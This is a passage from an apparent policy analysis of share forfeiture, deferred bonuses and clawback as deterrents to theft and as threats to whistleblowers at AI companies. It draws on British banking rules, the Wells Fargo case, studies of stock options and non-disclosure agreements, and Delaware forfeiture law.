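The calculation for the person seeking control is the most speculative. On these numbers, a hostage of a little over $10 million would be enough, but someone who valued success at $100 billion would have to stand to lose more than $1 billion. No plausible shareholding would deter a person who thinks that whoever controls the most capable AI will control much else. If the attempt succeeds, there may be nobody left who can seize the shares. The people best placed to try it are also likely to be senior managers, who may decide when the company seizes anyone's shares. Altman held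 no true equity in OpenAI in 2023, so a threat to his shares could not have restrained him.

Losing the shares might tip the balance for a thief who is already nearly deterred by the risk of prison and a ruined career. If the thief puts the expected cost of those risks at $900,000, another $200,000 in lost shares could be enough to make the theft not worthwhile. The critic has committed no crime, and the hostage may be most of what this person has to lose. The hostage therefore has the most influence over the critic and is least needed against the thief, whom the law already threatens with prison.

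The one-in-ten chance of detection is also a guess. Google and xAI each discovered, or say they discovered, that an engineer had copied files, but this doesn't show that detection is common, because the public hears only about the cases that someone notices. If companies missed nine thefts for each one they found, the record of prosecutions and lawsuits would look the same.

### The best case for hostages

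The simplest defence of these terms is that they keep people from leaving. Ding and, allegedly, Li copied files around the time they were moving to new ventures, so a company that loses fewer people should lose fewer secrets. Companies also usually give retention as the purpose. SpaceX's *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan* (2026) begins by saying that the company "seeks to secure and retain" the services of its staff. A Skype spokesman gave a similar defence of the clause that affected Lee, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Skype options turn out to be worthless*, a forum discussion started by TWAndrews (2011).

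Unvested shares probably keep some people in their jobs. A clause that threatens vested shares can keep people only if they know about it, and Lee apparently didn't when he resigned. One of TechCrunch's sources said that SpaceX employees often did not know about the dishonesty condition when they signed up. Companies also find that staff resent being unable to sell their shares. xAI let Li sell in the hope of keeping him, but he left anyway. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX moved a vesting date from May to April before its listing, which was expected to ease employees' worries about how much they could sell. Several xAI co-founders left after the merger with SpaceX, although founders usually have more shares at stake than anyone else.

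Keeping someone in a job also doesn't always make the company safer. As far as the reports show, Ding copied most of his files while working at Google with no immediate plan to resign. An unhappy engineer who stays another year to collect $2 million keeps access to the company's systems for that year. If the danger is theft or sabotage, the company might be better off letting that person leave with the money.

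Hostages look more useful against small leaks that leave a trail. An engineer who takes a slide presentation to a new job, or sends a friend a screenshot of an unreleased product, gains very little. If the engineer values the favour at $20,000 and the company has a 30% chance of tracing the leak, the expected loss from a $2 million hostage is $600,000, and almost nobody would take that risk. Prosecutors are unlikely to spend years on a screenshot, so losing the shares may be the only penalty people take seriously.

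But a warning often looks like a small, traceable leak too. An employee who sends a safety report to a journalist, or even to a regulator, leaves the same trail in the logs as one who sends it to a friend at a competitor. The penalty is also far too harsh for most careless leaks, which could make managers reluctant to impose it consistently. They might then use it mainly against people they already disliked, and employees would learn to fear annoying a manager more than mishandling a file.

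Finally, the defence correctly argues that hostages should become stronger as shareholdings grow and companies get better at detecting theft. With $10 million at stake instead of $2 million, the thief in the example expects to lose $1 million, which just matches the competitor's offer. The expected loss is also $1 million if the stake stays at $2 million but better monitoring raises the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two. Both changes together would raise it to $5 million, enough to deter most people who steal for money.

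Each extra dollar of shares at stake adds ten cents to the thief's expected loss and a whole dollar to the critic's. Better monitoring raises only the thief's expected loss, because the company would anyway identify a critic who published under their own name. A company that wants to stop theft without silencing public criticism should therefore improve detection before it puts more shares at stake. But monitoring also puts whistleblowers who try to stay anonymous at risk, since the logs that expose a thief can expose them too.

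As employees' shareholdings grow, the company also tends to lose control over them. Employees with $10 million on paper want cash, and companies that compete for them arrange tender offers or list their shares, as OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic have done. Wealth may make someone less tempted by a competitor's money, but if xAI's allegations are true, its engineer took the files soon after receiving about $7 million.

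A narrower clause could still deter some theft while removing most of the threat to critics. The contract might let the company take shares only after a court finds that the employee stole trade secrets. Suppose the thief's chance of losing the shares then falls from one in ten to one in twenty, because courts require more proof than managers do. The thief's expected loss would fall from $200,000 to $100,000, while a critic who has taken no files would risk almost nothing. The company would need to remain able to recover the shares or sale proceeds until the case ended, which could take years, as it did with Ding. Banks already defer bonuses and recover them years later, although mainly to discourage reckless risks and misconduct.

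## Deferred and recoverable bonuses in banking

British regulators require large banks to hold back part of their best-paid employees' bonuses for years, and to cancel or reclaim the money if serious misconduct or failures come to light. This resembles Becker and Stigler's bond for police officers, except that a regulator sets the main conditions for forfeiting the money and expects the employer to enforce them. Bankers had collected bonuses on profits that later turned into losses in the 2008 financial crisis, and many countries adopted such rules afterwards. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said in 2014 that pay schemes "overvalued the present and heavily discounted the future" (quoted in Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*).

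### Who has to wait, and for how much

The strictest rules apply to employees whose decisions could seriously damage the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, calls them material risk takers. They include senior managers, traders who can commit the bank to large positions and members of committees that approve new products. Banks should also consider including anyone in the best-paid 0.3 per cent of their staff. Barclays had 1,641 material risk takers in 2017, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. The deferral rules exempt small banks and risk takers who earn £660,000 or less in total, with no more than a third of it as a bonus.

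Everyone else must wait for at least 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and, on larger bonuses, 60 per cent of the rest. The bank pays the deferred part over at least four years, no faster than in equal yearly instalments. On a bonus of £1 million, the deferred part is £468,000 (£264,000 plus £204,000), which the bank can pay out at £117,000 a year. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar securities, which lose value if the bank does badly.

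### Malus and clawback

Until an instalment vests, the bank can reduce or cancel it. Bankers call this malus, a form of forfeiture. Under the rules, banks should use it when there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, when the bank or the employee's unit suffers a material downturn, or when risk management fails badly.

Once a bonus has vested, the bank can recover it only through clawback. A downturn alone is no longer grounds for recovery, but in the other cases the bank must make "all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount, even from someone who has left. The bonus remains subject to clawback for at least seven years after it is awarded. If an investigation is under way when that period ends, the bank can extend it to at least ten years for senior managers. For exempt risk takers at larger banks, the minimum is five years for any deferred part of the bonus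 and one year for the rest.

The bank makes the decision, usually through a committee of non-executive directors. In its guidance *Remuneration* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to give written reasons for any reduction, keep records that supervisors can inspect and let the employee respond to the accusation. During an investigation, the bank should freeze all the employee's unvested awards. It can also take money from a different year's bonus if the misconduct took a long time to emerge.

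Under the guidance, British banks should consider cutting the bonuses of staff who knew about misconduct, or should have known, and failed to report or address it, even if they took no part in it. OpenAI's terms created the opposite incentive, because departing employees stood to lose their units if they spoke out.

The rules also block some of the ways employees might escape the risk of losing their deferred bonuses. Risk takers may not buy insurance against this loss. If a rival bank hires one of them and replaces the unvested bonus, the replacement must have the same waiting and clawback periods. The old employer can still investigate the person's past conduct and notify the new one, which then has to cut the replacement award or try to recover it. Microsoft's 2023 plan to match the equity of OpenAI's staff would have freed them from OpenAI's threat, but a British bank can't free a recruit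 this way. At the largest banks, a contract term that breaks the deferral or clawback rules is void.

### Why Britain shortened the wait

Before October 2025, some senior managers had to wait seven years for the last instalment of a bonus, and another six to twelve months before they could sell any shares in it, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. Regulators first proposed five years for senior managers and four for other risk takers. After hearing from twenty respondents, they settled on four years for both groups. The new periods became compulsory in January 2026 for banks whose financial year is the calendar year. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, banks could also apply them to unvested bonuses from earlier years, so some managers who had accepted a seven-year wait could be paid sooner.

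The Prudential Regulation Authority announced the change in its policy statement *PS21/25* (2025), which says that shorter periods are simpler, bring Britain closer to other countries and help its banks compete for staff. It also cites an internal analysis showing that, in recent years, 70 per cent of bad outcomes from risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half did within three.

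That finding supports four years over three, as some banks had wanted. But it says less about how much money is still within reach, because the instalments start after one year. Suppose a senior manager receives a £1 million bonus. Under the old rules, the bank would have deferred £600,000 and, for the most senior roles, paid nothing until the third year. If it pays in equal yearly instalments, these are the amounts it could still cancel:

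| Misconduct discovered after | Still unpaid, old rules | Still unpaid, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3½ years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4½ years | £360,000 | £0 |
| 6½ years | £120,000 | £0 |

More than half of the bad outcomes in the regulator's analysis emerged after three years, by which time the new rules leave at most £117,000 of this bonus unpaid. The 70 per cent also covers only outcomes that somebody eventually discovered.

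The regulator answers that banks can freeze payments, take money from other years' bonuses and use clawback. The power over other years' bonuses matters a lot for a manager who stays. Someone who earns £1 million in bonuses every year has £1.17 million in unpaid instalments just after each award, and the bank could cancel all of it over something that happened long before. A manager who left three years ago has at most one instalment outstanding, and the bank would have to recover the rest from money it had already paid.

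The regulator also relied on Britain's separate rules that hold senior managers personally accountable. A year later, the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) proposed significantly reducing the number of roles that require enhanced checks under those rules.

### Recovery without fault in the United States

Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, a company listed on an American exchange that has to correct a material error in its accounts must recover whatever its executives were overpaid in the previous three financial years because of the error. According to a National Law Review comparison written when the British and American plans were both still proposals, the British one had broader triggers, but the American one left no discretion, even if the employee "had nothing to do with the issue".

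Suppose an executive received a $3 million bonus based on reported profits, but the corrected figures would have justified only $2.2 million. The company must recover the $800,000 difference, whether the executive falsified the accounts or a junior accountant made a mistake. Nobody has to prove fault, and the board can't choose whom to spare or punish.

But the rule takes back only the excess, which makes it a weak deterrent to fraud. The hostage is exactly as large as the gain, so the condition G < p × H fails whenever the chance of detection is below 100 per cent. An executive who gains $800,000 and has an even chance of being caught would expect to lose only $400,000. Deterrence therefore has to come from other penalties, such as prison.

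Anthropic's executives became subject to the rule when its shares were listed in November. But the rule applies to pay that depends on financial results or the share price. It does not cover shares that vest because the holder stayed in the job, which are the usual kind at AI companies.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, pressed its branches to sell more products to existing customers, and some employees met their targets by opening accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the authorities announced a penalty of $185 million. The abuses went back to 2002, and the bank had dismissed 5,300 people over five years for improper sales practices. According to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, the board said it hadn't known that figure until the authorities announced the penalty.

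Wells Fargo took back executive pay in two rounds. In 2016 John Stumpf, the chief executive, forfeited about $41 million in unvested shares, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, forfeited about $19 million. On 10 April 2017 the board announced that it was recovering another $28 million from Stumpf's earlier share awards and cancelling about $47 million of Tolstedt's vested options. Wells Fargo (2017) put the total, including pay taken from other executives, at more than $180 million and called the measures among the largest of their kind in corporate history.

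By cancelling Tolstedt's vested options, Wells Fargo did what OpenAI had only threatened to do to employees who left, but for a different reason. According to Keller's *Wells Fargo Board Blames Ex-CEO, Other Exec for Much of Fake Account* (2017), the board had determined that Tolstedt and Stumpf were among the senior managers who failed to heed warnings of the sales abuses. It found that Tolstedt and her colleagues had resisted scrutiny and played down the problem when forced to report, and that Stumpf had been too slow to investigate. Keller also reports the finding that executives had treated thousands of dismissed employees as rogues.

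Four of the bank's directors ran the investigation with help from an outside law firm, according to a California State Assembly document. Their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors were not neutral, since they had supervised both executives and would look better if managers had misled them. Their findings could still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to have someone outside the company check such decisions.

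Some employees had tried to warn the bank years earlier. In 2010 it dismissed a branch manager in the Los Angeles area who had reported two of his subordinates for suspected fraud, first to his superiors and then to the bank's ethics hotline. He had received good appraisals, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate whistleblower, fully restore lost earnings*. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that on 3 April 2017 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers for the department, ordered the bank to rehire him and pay $5.4 million, and that he had not found another job in banking by then. A week later, the board announced the second round of recoveries from Stumpf and Tolstedt.

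OSHA found that a Wells Fargo whistleblower's reports were "at least a contributing factor" in his dismissal. The bank denied this and planned to ask for a full hearing, so the order to rehire him was not final, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million* (2017).

In a second case, closer to the scandal itself, a branch manager in Pomona, California, complained that at least three bankers under her were opening accounts for customers and signing them up for products without their knowledge. The bank dismissed her in September 2011. In July 2017, OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay $577,500 (OSHA 2017).

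The orders show how a hostage meant to prevent misconduct can fail, though they do not establish that Stumpf or Tolstedt knew about either dismissal. The executives had tens of millions of dollars at risk, but this would restrain them only to the extent that they expected someone to find out. Branch employees were the people most likely to reveal the problem, and managers could dismiss them immediately. Each dismissal lowered the chance of detection and so made the executives' shares less effective as a hostage. A company that punishes staff for warning of a danger weakens any financial penalty it has set up for causing that danger.

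Deferred pay can also give a guilty executive a reason to hide a problem, because the next instalment arrives only if nobody finds out. This incentive gets stronger as the unpaid sum grows. Wells Fargo's board didn't give this as the reason Tolstedt had played down the abuses, and loyalty to a sales strategy that had worked for decades would also explain it.

British clawback rules would have let the bank recover only part of the executives' pay. A bank that learned of the misconduct in September 2016 could normally have reclaimed bonuses awarded since September 2009, but not those from roughly the first seven years of the abuses. The American rule on accounting errors would probably not have applied, because an unwanted account can harm a customer without materially changing the bank's reported profits.

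### When compulsory deferral backfires

Bankers may not take more care when they have to wait longer for their money, although regulators often assume they will. Hoffmann and colleagues show why with a model in which a bank's shareholders write a manager's contract and the manager chooses how much care to take over risk. Shareholders can't observe the care, but a careful manager makes the bank less likely to fail, so each year it survives is further evidence of care. A later bonus is therefore based on better evidence, but it also costs more because the manager is more impatient than the shareholders and wants compensation for the delay.

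The shareholders also want bankers to take less care than the public does, because they expect taxpayers to rescue the bank if it fails and so don't bear all the losses. A regulator can dictate when shareholders pay a banker's bonus, but the shareholders still decide how large it is, and so how much care to encourage.

Take a simple version in which the chance of failure is the same every year and the manager has no good offers elsewhere. The evidence then grows in proportion to the waiting time, t. Suppose that the manager's yearly discount rate on future pay is 25 percentage points higher than the shareholders' (an invented figure). The cost to shareholders of giving the manager a fixed incentive to take care is then proportional to

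e^(0.25t) / t

The cost of providing a given incentive is lowest when the bonus is deferred for four years, so shareholders would choose a four-year wait without any regulation. A seven-year minimum makes the same incentive about 21 per cent more expensive. Greater care requires a larger bonus, so the extra cost in money is greatest for the contracts that encourage the most care. Shareholders therefore settle for less care, although the regulator wanted more.

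A moderate minimum wait works better if the manager has good offers from other employers. Competition then fixes what the whole pay package must be worth to the manager, and shareholders get more care by paying later, when the evidence is better. Contracts that encourage a lot of care already have long waits, so the minimum affects only contracts that encourage less care and makes them relatively more expensive for shareholders. The model predicts that a sufficiently long minimum will still backfire.

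Compulsory clawback of bonuses adds nothing in this model. Shareholders would already make a deferred bonus depend on the bank's survival, and if they have to match other offers, they can move some of the pay into salary, which the clawback doesn't cover. Extending clawback to salaries would prevent this. British regulators seem to share the concern about pay shifting into salary, since they hope that shorter waits for bonuses will encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary.

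AI researchers have excellent offers from competitors, so going by the model, moderate deferral could make them more careful. But the model describes a manager whose carelessness might eventually bring down the company, not an engineer who steals files or an employee who wants to warn the public. Its result is also a prediction about conduct, not a measurement.

The regulator's figures on discovery show when harm came to light, not how much harm deferral prevented, so they don't measure conduct either. Comparing risk takers on either side of the £660,000 exemption threshold could provide better evidence. If deferral makes people more careful, those just above the threshold should cause fewer serious losses than colleagues in similar jobs just below it, at least among those with modest bonuses. The 2025 reform offers another test, since it cut the deferral period by three years for some senior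 managers but hardly changed it for many of their staff.

### Applying the banking rules to an AI company

If a senior manager at an AI company concealed a failed safety test so that a model could go on sale, rules like the British ones would require the company to consider cancelling that manager's deferred pay, and perhaps that of a colleague who knew and said nothing. Criticising the company's safety policy in an article would not by itself trigger such a review. The rules would also cover far fewer people than AI companies' share terms do. At Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees, they would cover the best-paid 0.3 per cent, or sixteen people, plus others whose jobs gave them dangerous powers.

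The British triggers could still be used against critics. "Misbehaviour" is broad enough that an angry manager could apply it to a leak, and banks can add their own criteria. Under the guidance, banks should consider damage to their reputation when deciding how much to take, and a justified warning may also cause such damage. Deferred pay has silenced people in finance too. The investment firm D. E. Shaw made leavers' deferred pay conditional on a statement that they had not complained to the authorities. A critic at a British bank at least has a right to respond and a regulator who can ask to see the file, neither of which OpenAI's departure papers offered.

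An AI version would also need a regulator able to judge whether a safety failure was serious and who was responsible for it. Bank supervisors can base such judgments on losses, fines and customer complaints. But a company might run a dangerous AI system for years without an accident. With no loss to trigger a seizure, its employees would receive all four years of instalments on schedule.

Malus and clawback apply only after harm has occurred, as would the seizure of a thief's shares. At a bank, the recovered money can pay for some of the damage. Wells Fargo's recoveries from its executives nearly equaled the $185 million penalty, though they did not help the two branch managers who had lost their jobs. If an AI system caused many deaths, a recovered bonus would compensate for almost none of the harm, so the rule would have been useful only if fear of losing the money had made someone more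 careful beforehand.

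## Studies of stock options, secrecy agreements and employee silence

Most research on why employees keep quiet deals with accounting fraud or bad working conditions at ordinary companies. It is relevant to two ways shares can silence employees. They may keep quiet because the news would hurt the company and lower the value of their shares (the incentive effect), or because speaking would let the company take the shares (the hostage effect).

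Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares and knows something that would cut the share price by 5 per cent. Publishing it would cost them $100,000 (the incentive effect). If their contract also lets the company cancel the shares of anyone who criticises it, publishing could cost them the whole $2 million (the hostage effect). An employee who leaks the information anonymously and is never identified avoids the hostage effect but still loses the $100,000. OpenAI's 2024 promises not to take vested units weakened the hostage effect but not the incentive effect, since former staff still owned the units.

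### Options at companies accused of misreporting

Options strengthen the incentive effect. An option to buy a share for $20 yields $10 when the share price is $30. If the share price falls by a fifth, to $24, the option yields $4, which is 60 per cent less.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied options that companies granted to ordinary employees. They started from lawsuits, filed between 1996 and 2011, in which shareholders alleged that a company had misreported its accounts. The sample had 784 cases at 663 companies, according to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches. The comparison group was every other company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation. Posner (2016) gives the average grants in a summary of the study:

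| Companies and period | Shares covered by options granted to ordinary employees, as a percentage of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Not accused | 1.62% |

Companies accused of misreporting that had no whistleblower granted options over 2.44 per cent of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 1.37 per cent at those where an employee went to the authorities or the press. The options that employees already held covered 6.14 per cent and 3.47 per cent of shares respectively.

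Call and colleagues concluded that the pattern is consistent with managers granting options to discourage whistleblowing. One of the researchers told the Wall Street Journal, "Companies compensate you for not speaking up." But they called their evidence circumstantial, because they could not observe why any employee had spoken up or kept quiet. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) agreed that the evidence was circumstantial and called it "puzzling in several respects".

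The sums look small. At a hypothetical company worth $1 billion with 1,000 employees, options over 6.14 per cent of the shares would cover $61,400 of shares per employee, and options over 3.47 per cent would cover $34,700. If exposure cut the share price by 30 per cent, the average employee would lose at most about $18,400 or $10,400 respectively. The $8,000 difference is small compared with the risk of losing a job. An accountant senior enough to see the fraud might hold far more than the average, but the percentages are totals for the whole workforce and don't show individual holdings.

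Ordinary business reasons could also explain much of the pattern. A fast-growing company short of cash pays its staff in options, and its managers feel pressure to report profits that justify a high share price. When the misreporting is discovered, the share price collapses, hiring stops and the grants shrink. The sample includes the technology boom of the late 1990s, when many companies were in this position. The averages fit this explanation fairly well, because the accused companies were already granting more options than others before the misreporting began. That earlier difference makes up nearly two-thirds of the later gap, and the accused companies' grants rose only about 15 per cent above their own previous level.

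Among the accused companies, those with whistleblowers had granted fewer options. A boom does less to explain this difference, but weak lawsuits could. Shareholders' lawyers tend to sue when a share price crashes, and the share prices of technology companies, which grant a lot of options, crash often. If some of those lawsuits had little basis, employees at those companies had no fraud to report. The comparison also rests on few companies. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, reports that only about a tenth of the sample had a whistleblower, which is roughly 66 companies.

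The sample could also understate a real effect, because it includes only companies whose fraud was discovered. If options kept everyone quiet at other companies, those frauds may never have been found.

*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, companies did more to manage their reported earnings through real business decisions, such as postponing spending to reach a profit target. The study tested two of the business explanations, shortage of cash and an overvalued share price, and neither accounted for this. Options may well influence what ordinary employees do or tolerate for the sake of the share price, although the study did not measure whistleblowing.

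Even a reliable link between options and silence would combine an incentive effect with a hostage effect. Employees with options have an incentive to stay silent because reporting fraud can lower the share price. Those fired for reporting it also forfeit their unvested options and may have to exercise the rest quickly. Call and colleagues had no data on vesting, so they could not separate the two effects.

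### Asking managers what they would do

An experiment can vary the stock options while keeping everything else the same. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people, most of them managers or executives, who had received stock options. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that the division manager keeps recording expenses as assets, which inflates profits. Options make up about 80 per cent of the department manager's pay.

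In some versions a quarter of the options vested the next day, and in others only after four years. The share price was always $30, but the exercise price was either $20, which made the options valuable, or $40, which made them worthless at the time. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

Participants were most willing to report, with an average of 6.04, when their options were valuable and about to vest, even though they seemed to have the most to lose. They may have meant to sell first, but people who were willing to sell were no more likely than others to say they would report, which counts against this explanation. Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65 per cent said they would sell on discovering the fraud, and 85 per cent recognised this as insider trading.

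A comparison group of 216 people without such options averaged 5.85, against 5.69 for the option holders. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are also compatible with options reducing the score by nearly half a point. More than half of the comparison group had held options at some time, which makes the result less certain still. Since the hotline was anonymous, the hostage effect should have been weak, and the experiment showed no sign of a large incentive effect. Participants may also have overstated their willingness to report fraud, since saying so to a researcher is easy. Their average was close to 6 out of 7, but only one accused company in ten had a whistleblower.

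AI companies now pay largely in restricted stock units, and the findings on restricted shares are also mixed. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers’ Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared managers who could sell their shares freely with managers who could not. Restricted shares made managers more likely to report wrongdoing when the law offered whistleblowers a large reward, but could discourage reporting when it did not. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that a longer vesting period was associated with more willingness to report at public companies and less at private ones. If that held for AI companies, a longer vesting period at Anthropic would have switched from discouraging whistleblowing to encouraging it as soon as the company listed, which is hard to believe.

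### When three states narrowed secrecy agreements

The best evidence that contracts silence people comes from workers who mostly had no shares at stake. More than half of American workers have signed a non-disclosure agreement, often alongside a promise not to criticise the employer. Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 and 2020 stopped employers from using such agreements to hide unlawful conduct, though New Jersey's law covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment.

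In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied what happened after the laws on Glassdoor, a website where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. The states passed other measures against harassment at the same time, which might have made workplaces better, so simply comparing ratings before and after the laws could mislead. The researchers therefore also compared industries where secrecy agreements are common with industries where they are rarer, and the three states with the rest of the country.

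In finance, for example, about 70 per cent of workers had signed an agreement, compared with about 41 per cent in construction. If the agreements had been suppressing bad reviews, California's ratings in finance should have fallen relative to those in construction after its law took effect, and by more than in states without such a law.

From about 3.65 million reviews, the researchers estimated that ratings would fall by 0.27 stars in an industry where everyone had signed a secrecy agreement, relative to one where nobody had. That implies a fall of about 0.08 stars in finance relative to construction. In an industry with average coverage, where about 60 per cent had signed, the estimated fall is 0.16 stars, or nearly 5 per cent of the average rating. The 0.16 figure assumes that the effect grows in proportion to coverage, because no industry had coverage near zero.

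One-star reviews became 16 per cent more common and five-star reviews about 14 per cent less common. Workers wrote about 8 per cent more under "cons" but no more under "pros". Mentions of harassment or bullying rose from about 1.9 per cent of reviews to 2.3 per cent. Reviewers also became 20 per cent less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. The final version of the study, published in 2026, has similar results, with ratings down about 6 per cent and mentions of harassment up 24 per cent, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

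In *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited these agreements, which suggests that the lower ratings did not reflect worse workplaces. Journalists also seem to have heard more after the limits took effect. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found that the laws led to more news about affected companies, especially about legal problems and social responsibility, and that the articles became more negative.

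The changes in contract law probably don't explain all of the effects on ratings and concealment. The same laws strengthened protection against retaliation, and Sockin and colleagues attribute 20 to 30 per cent of these effects to news coverage of secrecy agreements around the time the laws passed. Ratings also dipped for a while after the scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein, more than a year before the laws passed.

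The incentive effect can't explain much of this silence, because a bad review of a workplace barely moves a share price. The workers had apparently feared that their employer would use a contract against them. The hostage effect relies on the same fear, but these employers threatened lawsuits rather than the loss of shares. The fear also extended to criticism that the laws didn't cover, since ratings of senior management and career opportunities fell as well, and a poor manager or a dead-end job is seldom unlawful. Many workers had probably avoided criticism in general because they didn't know exactly what they had promised, which was also true of some people who signed OpenAI's agreements.

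### What AI employees may keep from reviewers

There is much less evidence from inside AI companies. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has designed a survey to find out what stops AI company staff from speaking up. It includes questions only an insider could answer, to weed out impostors. AIWI has also collected six cases of named whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. The collection describes the consequences these people faced for speaking up, but it can't show how many of their colleagues stayed silent, or why.

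The policy brief *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* refers to anonymous surveys in which employees said they were afraid of retaliation. Retaliation could mean dismissal, a bad reference or the loss of shares. No published figure appears to show how many AI employees fear losing their equity in particular.

Employee silence would also weaken third-party compliance reviews, a newer safety check in which an independent firm examines whether an AI company follows its own safety rules. Anthropic had already promised to commission such reviews when Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discussed them in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Reviewers who interview employees depend on their candour, and Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to hold back. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry that talking to the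 reviewer breaches a confidentiality agreement.

Employees may also want to protect their pay. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that the release of a model or a rise in the company's value could influence AI staff in the same way. This is a reasonable worry, but the evidence comes from outside the AI industry.

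Some of the remedies Homewood and colleagues suggest would weaken only the hostage effect. If interviews are truly anonymous, the company can't tell whose shares to take, and a clear statement of what confidentiality agreements allow would reassure people who fear breaching one. Neither helps with an employee who holds $10 million in shares and expects an honest answer to delay a product and reduce their value. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance, which could in principle offset that loss but would have to be very large.

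### From accounting fraud to warnings about AI

Stock options give employees one of the strongest incentives to stay silent when the misconduct is accounting fraud. The fraud props up the share price, so exposing it immediately reduces the value of their options. A warning about AI may not lower the share price. Anthropic completed a record stock market listing two months after Coxon's widely read post about the danger of human extinction. Investors had heard such warnings before, and some may take them as a sign of how powerful the company's products are. Proof that a company had hidden a failed safety test would be more likely to drive away customers or bring in regulators. The incentive to stay silent should therefore be strongest for employees with the most specific evidence.

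AI employees also have far more at stake than the average worker in the options example. An employee with $10 million in shares loses $100,000 if the price falls by 1 per cent. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning two months before the first would have vested, not by speaking out, so his case does not illustrate the hostage effect. But he made a point of telling Axios that he had left without them, and evidently thought that owning them would have made his warning less believable.

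Shares can also give employees a reason to speak up. An AI disaster might ruin the company, so someone who can't sell for years has a financial interest in getting a serious danger fixed, preferably without publicity. That interest weakens once they can sell on any trading day, as shown by the managers in the experiment who planned to sell after discovering a fraud.

The Glassdoor results apply to AI companies in one respect, because their staff sign similar agreements and are often just as unsure what the agreements forbid. But a researcher who warns the public under their own name takes a much bigger risk than an anonymous reviewer. The laws also protected only people who described unlawful conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's law took effect in January 2019, but OpenAI continued to demand silence from departing employees until 2024.

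None of these researchers compared companies that could punish speech by seizing an employee's shares with companies that could not, so the size of the hostage effect remains unknown. Someone could estimate it from OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 by counting how often its former employees criticised the company in public before and after that month, and doing the same for former Google DeepMind employees, whose contracts apparently did not change then. If criticism rose much more among OpenAI's former staff, the threat of losing shares had probably silenced some of them.

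But the scandal gave these people something new to criticise, and OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism when it promised not to take their units. People with mutual clauses, whom OpenAI did not automatically release, would make a useful comparison because they lived through the same scandal. However, there were few of them, and most had been senior enough to have other reasons for keeping quiet.

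## Forfeiture clauses in the Delaware and California courts

For many AI employees, whether a company can take their shares when they leave may depend on whether Delaware or California law applies. OpenAI and Anthropic are organised under Delaware law, but many of their researchers work in California, which protects employees unusually strongly. If someone leaves to join a competitor, Delaware's courts will generally let the company take the deferred pay or shares that its contract puts at risk, while California's courts have refused to allow this.

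### Paying to compete

Six partners of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial services firm, resigned in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. Their partnership agreement spread much of a departing partner's money over four yearly instalments, and the firm could keep any instalment that fell due after the partner began competing. A partner who was owed $1 million in instalments and joined a competitor in the third year would get only $500,000. Cantor withheld sums ranging from just under $100,000 to over $5 million.

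Delaware judges enforce a non-compete clause, which bars people who leave from working for competitors, only if its length and geographic reach are reasonable and it protects a legitimate business interest. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's business disputes, applied a similar test to Cantor's forfeiture clause and ruled for the partners, largely because it found the clause's four-year period too long. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (Traynor, 2024).

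The court reasoned that a non-compete clause can deprive people of their livelihood, and that a judge can enforce it by ordering them to stop working. Cantor's partners could work wherever they liked, but they had agreed that Cantor would owe them certain payments only if they didn't compete. The court therefore did not treat the loss of those payments as a penalty for breaking a promise. Lawyers call this approach the employee choice doctrine. The court also relied on Delaware's partnership statute, which gives priority to freedom of contract and permits forfeitures that judges would normally view with suspicion.

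Cantor asked a court in Hong Kong, where the partners had worked, to stop two of them from competing. The court refused and held that the non-compete clause in their employment contracts was unenforceable, but Cantor still withheld their deferred money.

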